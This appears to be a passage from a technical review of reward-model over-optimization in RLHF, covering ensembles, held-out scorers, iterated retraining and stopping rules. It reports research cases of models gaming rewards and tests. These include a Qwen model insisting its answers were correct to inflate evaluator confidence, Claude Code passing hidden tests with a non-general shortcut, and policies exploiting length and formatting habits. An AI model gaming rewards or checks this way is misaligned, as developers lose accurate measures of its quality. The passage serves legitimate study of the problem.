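Suppose the threshold is 0.3, the budget is 3, and the search submits three checkpoints, each with its average score on the same 1,000 prompts:

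| Checkpoint | Scorer A | Scorer B | Reply to the search | Budget left | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | about 1.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.7 |

Checkpoint 2 uses a confident tone that by chance won many comparisons in A's half of the data but not in B's, so the gate removes most of the false gain. Checkpoint 3 writes much longer answers. Annotators in both halves overvalued length, so the two scores agree, and the search selects the worst of the three checkpoints without using any budget.

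Thresholdout's guarantee does not apply to this gate, even for errors that the scorers don't share, because the theorem covers averages over a random sample and B's score for an answer is not an average over B's comparisons. Averaging over 1,000 prompts doesn't help, because the same comparisons influence B's scores on all of them. A guarantee for single answers would need a new proof, and Liu and colleagues count the question of when optimizing a learned reward is safe among the field's most important open problems. The theorem would cover a simpler check that uses the second half of the comparisons as an ordinary test set to measure how often a candidate scorer agrees with the annotators.

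SparseValidate can also test whether B scores a policy well below A, but the number of possible histories again multiplies the risk of error. Suppose that risk is one in a million for a policy chosen in advance. If the search runs at most 1,000 checks and stops at the first disagreement, the overall risk is at most 0.1%. If it continues until the second disagreement, that bound rises to 50%.

Checking every answer during reinforcement learning would also use up the budget quickly. If A exceeded B by more than the threshold on 1% of answers, a run with 512 answers per step would exhaust a budget of 100 in about 20 steps.

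### Evidence from ensembles

Without the noise and the budget, the gate resembles a rule that always uses the lower of two scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores, which were to take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, the average is 3 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the average gives 1.

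The gold scorer was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the results below are for proxies with 44 million. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30%, or by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were reversed at random. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance prevented over-optimization in both cases, but simply averaging the scores prevented it only without the reversed labels.

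In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the remaining decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

These results favor ensembles because the gold scorer supplied the labels and the label errors were random. If the labels had come from human annotators who all liked long answers, the five models would have learned the same error. The experiment also didn't test a split like the one between A and B. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the comparisons because training on fewer makes a scorer worse, and splitting the data does the same to each scorer.

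Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the one choosing the answers scored its choices higher than the others did, so they were weaker checks on it.

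On a summarization task, the largest scorers produced these win rates against the original policy when used for best-of-n:

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, measured over-optimization was greater with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with this judge. A reserve scorer should therefore differ from the first in both pretraining and preference data, which the random split between A and B doesn't achieve.

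### Errors that all the scorers share

Even in the ensembles with different pretraining, the reward models shared flaws. In the reinforcement-learning runs by Eisenstein and colleagues, the share of helpfulness answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source text. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case the reward models rewarded the same change, so combining their scores didn't prevent it.

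Disagreement among scorers is still a useful warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the spread of scores from models trained with different data splits or seeds to flag answers unlike those in the training data. But scorers can agree on an unfamiliar answer because they all extrapolate in the same way. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues was inconclusive for the same reason.

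Afrin and Shihab also show how little a large panel can add. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In their measurements, a panel of four was worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another language-model judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

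A separate test used panels of one to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Averaging all five judges' scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than relying on single judges did. The average picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, only 2.8 percentage points more than single judges, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

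Averaging scorers can remove only the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes how quickly averaging removes these errors for reward models from different training runs. An error common to all runs remains no matter how many models the developer adds.

Reinforcement learning can find such errors even when the scorers come from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen model on grade-school math and rewarded it based on how confident evaluators were that its answers were correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insist that its answer was right and to repeat it. Adding frozen evaluators from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families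 made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

A small amount of independent information worked better. When the team went back to self-evaluation and included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model being trained couldn't tell which problems the evaluator had answers for, so empty assurances were a less reliable way to earn reward. The experiment used one small model and problems with definite answers, so it doesn't show that 1% would be enough for open-ended writing.

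Hidden tests for programs have the same weakness as a second scorer. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests three times with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. The tests covered the possible inputs poorly, so holding some back didn't help. *EvilGenie* reports no other exploit that passed every hidden test of a clearly specified problem.

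### Checking and training are different uses

A scorer that contributes to the reward can no longer serve as an independent check. Suppose every answer is equally good, and scorers A and B have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer picks the answer that A scores highest out of 1,024, A's score for that answer will be too high by 3.25 points on average. B's error on the same answer still averages zero, so the average difference between the two scores equals A's full overestimate.

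If the developer chooses by the average of A and B, the winner's error falls to 2.3 points. But both scorers now overrate the winner by that amount on average, so the gap between them averages zero. Adding B to the reward therefore reduces the error, but the developer can no longer measure it by comparing the two scorers. A developer with three scorers could train on two and hold out the third, much as the reference panel in the rubric experiments graded answers without affecting training.

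A check can still be useful if it only determines when to stop. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when validation accuracy fell would have avoided the collapse they observed, though the evaluator would have remained just as easy to fool. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a separate detector of reward hacking to stop training early. With a Llama 2 model, this gave better results, as judged by GPT-4, than a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

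*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a stricter separation for agents that revise their own instructions. The system fixes a set of hidden test cases at the start, never shows them to the agents, and records only the overall pass rate after each round. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The paper describes this close match as unlikely to be a coincidence, but the hidden gain is only two more cases passed. The other hidden sets contain four to eight cases, so a single case changes the result by 12 to 25 points.

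### How selection wears out the reserve

Even a scorer that never contributes to the reward loses some independence when a developer uses it to choose among checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and B's errors on their average scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. B will overrate the checkpoint it ranks first by about 0.19 points on average. Checkpoints from one run usually resemble one another, which reduces this effect. But if the developer bases the next run on the top-ranked checkpoint and selects with B again, the later candidates also depend on B's errors.

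*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* measures how reuse makes an ordinary test set less reliable. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and scores on the test set determined which change, if any, to adopt. With 2,000 test examples and a rule of always adopting the best-scoring change, 75 of the changes adopted across 30 runs, about 19%, did not improve accuracy on 50,000 separate examples.

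The paper's method, REUSE, made no false promotions and ended with almost the same true improvement, 7.02 points compared with 7.04. Like the Generic Holdout, it returns only the decision to the search and requires enough evidence to cover every possible history of decisions. A standard correction for the number of tests also prevented every false promotion, so most of them may have come from testing many candidates rather than from adaptivity. However, that correction ended with an improvement of only 2.35 points. The reused test set also overstated the simple method's total improvement by only 0.43 points.

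REUSE requires stronger evidence for a promotion as the reserve is used more. Suppose two programs give different results on 10% of the examples, the test set has 2,000 examples, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of any false promotion. By the paper's approximate formula, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 points in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, the improvement must be about 6 points to be reliably detected. Detecting 2.7 points then would take about 10,000 examples.

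## Replacing the scorer and deciding when to stop

Developers can also replace a scorer with one trained on the language model's latest answers, or stop training before the model has exploited the scorer too far. Fresh labels can correct some systematic errors that remain after developers add noise, make feedback coarser or use a second scorer built from the same data. In one simulated study, most of the benefit of replacing the scorer came in the first three rounds. Developers need some evidence about true reward to decide when to stop, and the limits that laboratories report are based on experience.

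### Labels on the model's current answers

In the linear example with a hidden penalty, the scorer learned from ordinary answers, for which the penalty hardly matters. It promises the search 14.1 points for every unit of distance in the chosen direction. The true reward changes by 7.1r − 10r², so its slope at distance r is

7.1 − 20r.

At r = 0.5 the slope is −2.9, so moving further makes the answers worse. More comparisons of ordinary answers would remove the scorer's random errors and lower its estimate of the slope from 14.1 to 7.1, which is still positive. Comparisons of answers written at r = 0.5 would reveal the negative slope, and even a linear scorer, which can't represent the penalty, would then send the search back. That scorer would be accurate only for answers near the current ones, so the developer would have to repeat the process as the model moved.

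Fresh labels don't correct the annotators' own biases, such as overvaluing length.

A cheaper option, which needs no new labels, is to give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current model's answers. On summarization and chatbot data, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this produces better final policies than standard training. But reweighting can't supply information about kinds of answers missing from the old comparisons.

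### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much retraining should help. With one scorer, a policy at distance d (the square root of its KL divergence) gains d(α − β log d) in true reward. Suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds and trains a new scorer before each. Every round then covers d/k and gains

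(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds β × d × log k. For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 10, which corresponds to 100 nats:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 4.55 |

With a single scorer, the policy has gone far past its peak and lost more than half of its best gain. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.39 points. The fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. The gains can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

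The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, but a policy should over-optimize less against a scorer trained on more comparisons, and later rounds may have less left to improve. It also assumes that distances add up, which requires each round to continue in the same direction. If a new scorer moved the policy at a right angle to the previous round, two rounds of 5 would leave it at a distance of only 7.1, or 50 nats. Retraining also doesn't change the α term, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

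### Four rounds in simulation

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole cycle four times. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer chose the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy and optimized a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

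Training on the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores. Training on only the latest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, gave lower scores but still clearly beat the first round. The first scorer was also trained on 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement can't come only from having more data. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while in the fourth round it stayed positive with all three ways of combining data.

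Combining the scorers themselves helped less. With the small proxies, averaging the scores or the weights of all scorers so far was no better overall than using the newest one. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as keeping all the data.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. Policies carried over from one round to the next never recovered from early over-optimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimized badly did not recover.

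For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The formula also predicts shrinking gains, since going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, from two to three 0.41βd, and from three to four 0.29βd. But the experiment doesn't test the formula directly. In the most successful version, the policy returned to its starting point every round, so the distances didn't accumulate across rounds.

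### More frequent updates

Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to the current model, but each round requires retraining the scorer and the policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 simulated human choices. One schedule collected all the choices before training. Another retrained the scorer and policy from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 choices, or 25,600 choices. A third updated both models a little after every batch.

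With frequent updates and a method that looks for informative pairs of answers, training on fewer than 20,000 choices matched the result of training on 200,000 collected in advance. That reduction reflects the whole method, so it doesn't measure the value of fresh labels alone. Frequent updates didn't prevent collapse in earlier online algorithms, which improved and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal avoided this. The same simulator supplied the choices and judged the final models, so the experiment can't detect errors in the simulated preferences.

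### New scorers with new flaws

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether correcting the flaws that a policy has exploited makes a scorer safe. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counseling patients, using a reward model built on about 30,000 comparisons. The reward model's scores kept rising, but the trained model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Eventually, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

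The team then added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the exploited habits. Training against the new scorer led to the same rise and decline, mostly through different habits. The old and new scorers had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so ordinary validation would not have distinguished them.

This was a weaker remedy than fresh human labels. The team chose the preferred replies partly because the old scorer rated them highly, so the new pairs could pass on its remaining errors. After a single round of corrections, the policy can also still learn to exploit other flaws in the scorer.

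Their alternative, Dynalize, changes the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the scorer seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, and a judge then subtracts 0.5 points from any answer that shows the habit. With the original scorer, this raised the peak benchmark score to 3.92 and the final score to 3.80. The method needs no new human labels, but it can only penalize habits that have already appeared and that the language model identifies as undesirable.

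Retraining can even reinforce a scorer's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes a cycle in which the scorer learns only from the current policy's answers. The policy therefore influences the next scorer, but standard training ignores this influence. In the paper's small neural-network tests, the cycle was especially likely to go wrong when the scorer was too simple to represent the true reward. The paper proposes a penalty that accounts for the policy's influence on the next scorer. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this penalty produced better answers than standard retraining. Keeping old comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did, also weakens that influence, though their experiment didn't test this mechanism.

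### Forecasting the effect of a new scorer

Before training against a replacement, a developer can estimate which habits it will encourage. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the approximation

change in a feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, new score − old score),

where κ depends on the training setup, and the covariance compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt have ten headers and the rest have none. If the new scorer adds 0.3 points to answers with headers and 0.1 to the others, the covariance is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and headers should become more common. If it adds 0.3 to every answer, the covariance is zero, because reinforcement learning responds only to differences between answers.

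The team made eight edited scorers that placed more or less value on features such as headers and lists. They trained six starting policies against each one and against an unedited control, for a total of 54 runs. Answer length grew out of control with two of the edited scorers, so the main analysis covers the other six. For these six, the forecasts agreed across starting policies on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 predictions were correct. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in headers, lists and length after 200 steps.

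Over-optimization, measured as the gap between the proxy score and the score from stronger judges, was harder to forecast. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on this gap had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking had also reversed, so a developer who chose an edit after a 30-step trial would probably have chosen badly.

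Scorers trained on more comparisons were more predictable. The team replaced the original scorer, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with three others trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All three reduced the gap and raised the judges' scores, and their ranking at step 200 matched the forecast. Formatting and length still increased under all three. These tests used only one policy size, 1.7 billion parameters.

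### Why the proxy score gives no warning

A training algorithm raises the proxy score whether the gain comes from better answers or from the scorer's errors. In the linear example, the proxy score rises at the same rate before and after true reward peaks. In all four main runs of the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, even when the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier.

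A second scorer can add some information. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chat models for its social apps. The team trained against a reward model that scores each answer separately, but also used a reward model that compares two answers directly when evaluating new versions. Both reward models learned from the same preference data, so they may overrate the same habits in the chat models' answers.

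### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. Their self-internalization gap compares how a model writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the model gives to these answers with the rubric present.
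3. Calculate the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.70 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, the gap is −0.10. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the model's writing without the rubric resembles its writing with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between these two ways of writing. One plausible reason the gap is useful is that a model trying to follow a rubric writes different answers from one that has learned to satisfy a careless judge.

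Within each run, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero in the middle of training under the weak judge and then leveled off or widened, while under the strong judge it kept shrinking until the end. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The evidence is promising but limited. Two quantities that both improve for most of a run will be highly correlated even if one is a poor guide to when the other peaks. An error of 100 steps can matter, since the HealthBench score of the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200. The team trained each configuration only once, although the pattern also appeared with larger policies. A developer can recognize a peak only after passing it, so using the gap requires saving checkpoints and returning to an earlier one.

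The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. With the strong judge, the gap improved until the last checkpoint, yet judges without access to the rubrics preferred the original model. The gap is also difficult to use with an ordinary reward model, which has no written criteria to put in the instructions.

### KL limits and outside evaluations

A KL limit is easier to apply than the self-internalization gap, but the right limit depends on the scorer. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, as in the retraining example, true reward peaks at 20 nats on the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues. The peak would move to 7 nats if β were 25% higher and to 106 nats if it were 25% lower. A developer also needs measurements of true reward to estimate α and β.

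Divergence is an uncertain warning sign as well. In exploratory analyses by Wang and colleagues, the edits that moved the policy furthest also did the most damage late in training. In a follow-up test, one kind of edit again moved policies further, but the judges' scores didn't fall with the extra distance. The team recommends tracking divergence alongside the behavior the developer wants to change.

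Some developers reset the reference policy during training, which lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed limit would allow. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets worked better than gradually weakening the KL penalty, according to the paper because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has already found.

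Theory can supply a cautious stopping rule in simpler settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives one from the angle between the proxy and true rewards, though nobody knows that angle for a language model. The rule prevented a decline in every test, but stopping early meant missing an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Outside evaluations measure quality more directly. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when the model's scores on separate tasks indicate over-optimization. In simulations that mixed healthy and over-optimized runs, 98% of its stops were correct, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, including one that stopped runs after a fixed share of training, either stopped far too many healthy runs or missed about half of the over-optimized ones. The method still needs to be tested on real training runs.

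Human comparisons cost more but work for open-ended tasks. Suppose annotators compare the current model with an earlier checkpoint, and the current model wins only 45% of the time. About 600 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the decline, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models were equally good. Detecting a win rate of 48% would take about 3,900. Repeating the test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 40% over ten independent checks.

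A developer can use the same human comparisons of the current model's answers first to measure how often the old scorer predicts which answer people chose, and then to help train the next scorer.

### Limits and schedules in practice

The clearest published limit comes from DeepSeek. The team used preference scores only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, and *DeepSeek-R1* states in its conclusion that they run reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps" on tasks without a reliable reward signal. Both limits come from the team's experience of reward hacking, and the paper gives no formula for them.

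Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week, using fresh human feedback. Meta developed 15 model versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks, and retrained its reward models for each. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests. These tests give Meta a check outside the reward model, but they measure how much people use the product, which may differ from how much it benefits them.

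None of these reports derives its limit or schedule from theory. Nie and colleagues describe the size of each update as a balance between making progress and avoiding overfitting. Asghari and colleagues say they developed their training methods, including the settings, by trial and error.

The theory of reused test sets does not cover reward models, and it would not give a precise query limit even if it did. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its n²ε⁴ rule applied to the 66,000 comparisons behind DeepSeek's helpfulness scorer allows about 436,000 queries for an error of 0.1, but only 27,000 for an error of 0.05. It is a coincidence that DeepSeek's maximum of about 205,000 preference scores lies between these figures. The exposure measurements by Lyu and colleagues come closer to giving a usable limit because they predict how many steps a known flaw will take to spread, but that prediction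 also depends on a curve fitted to experiments.
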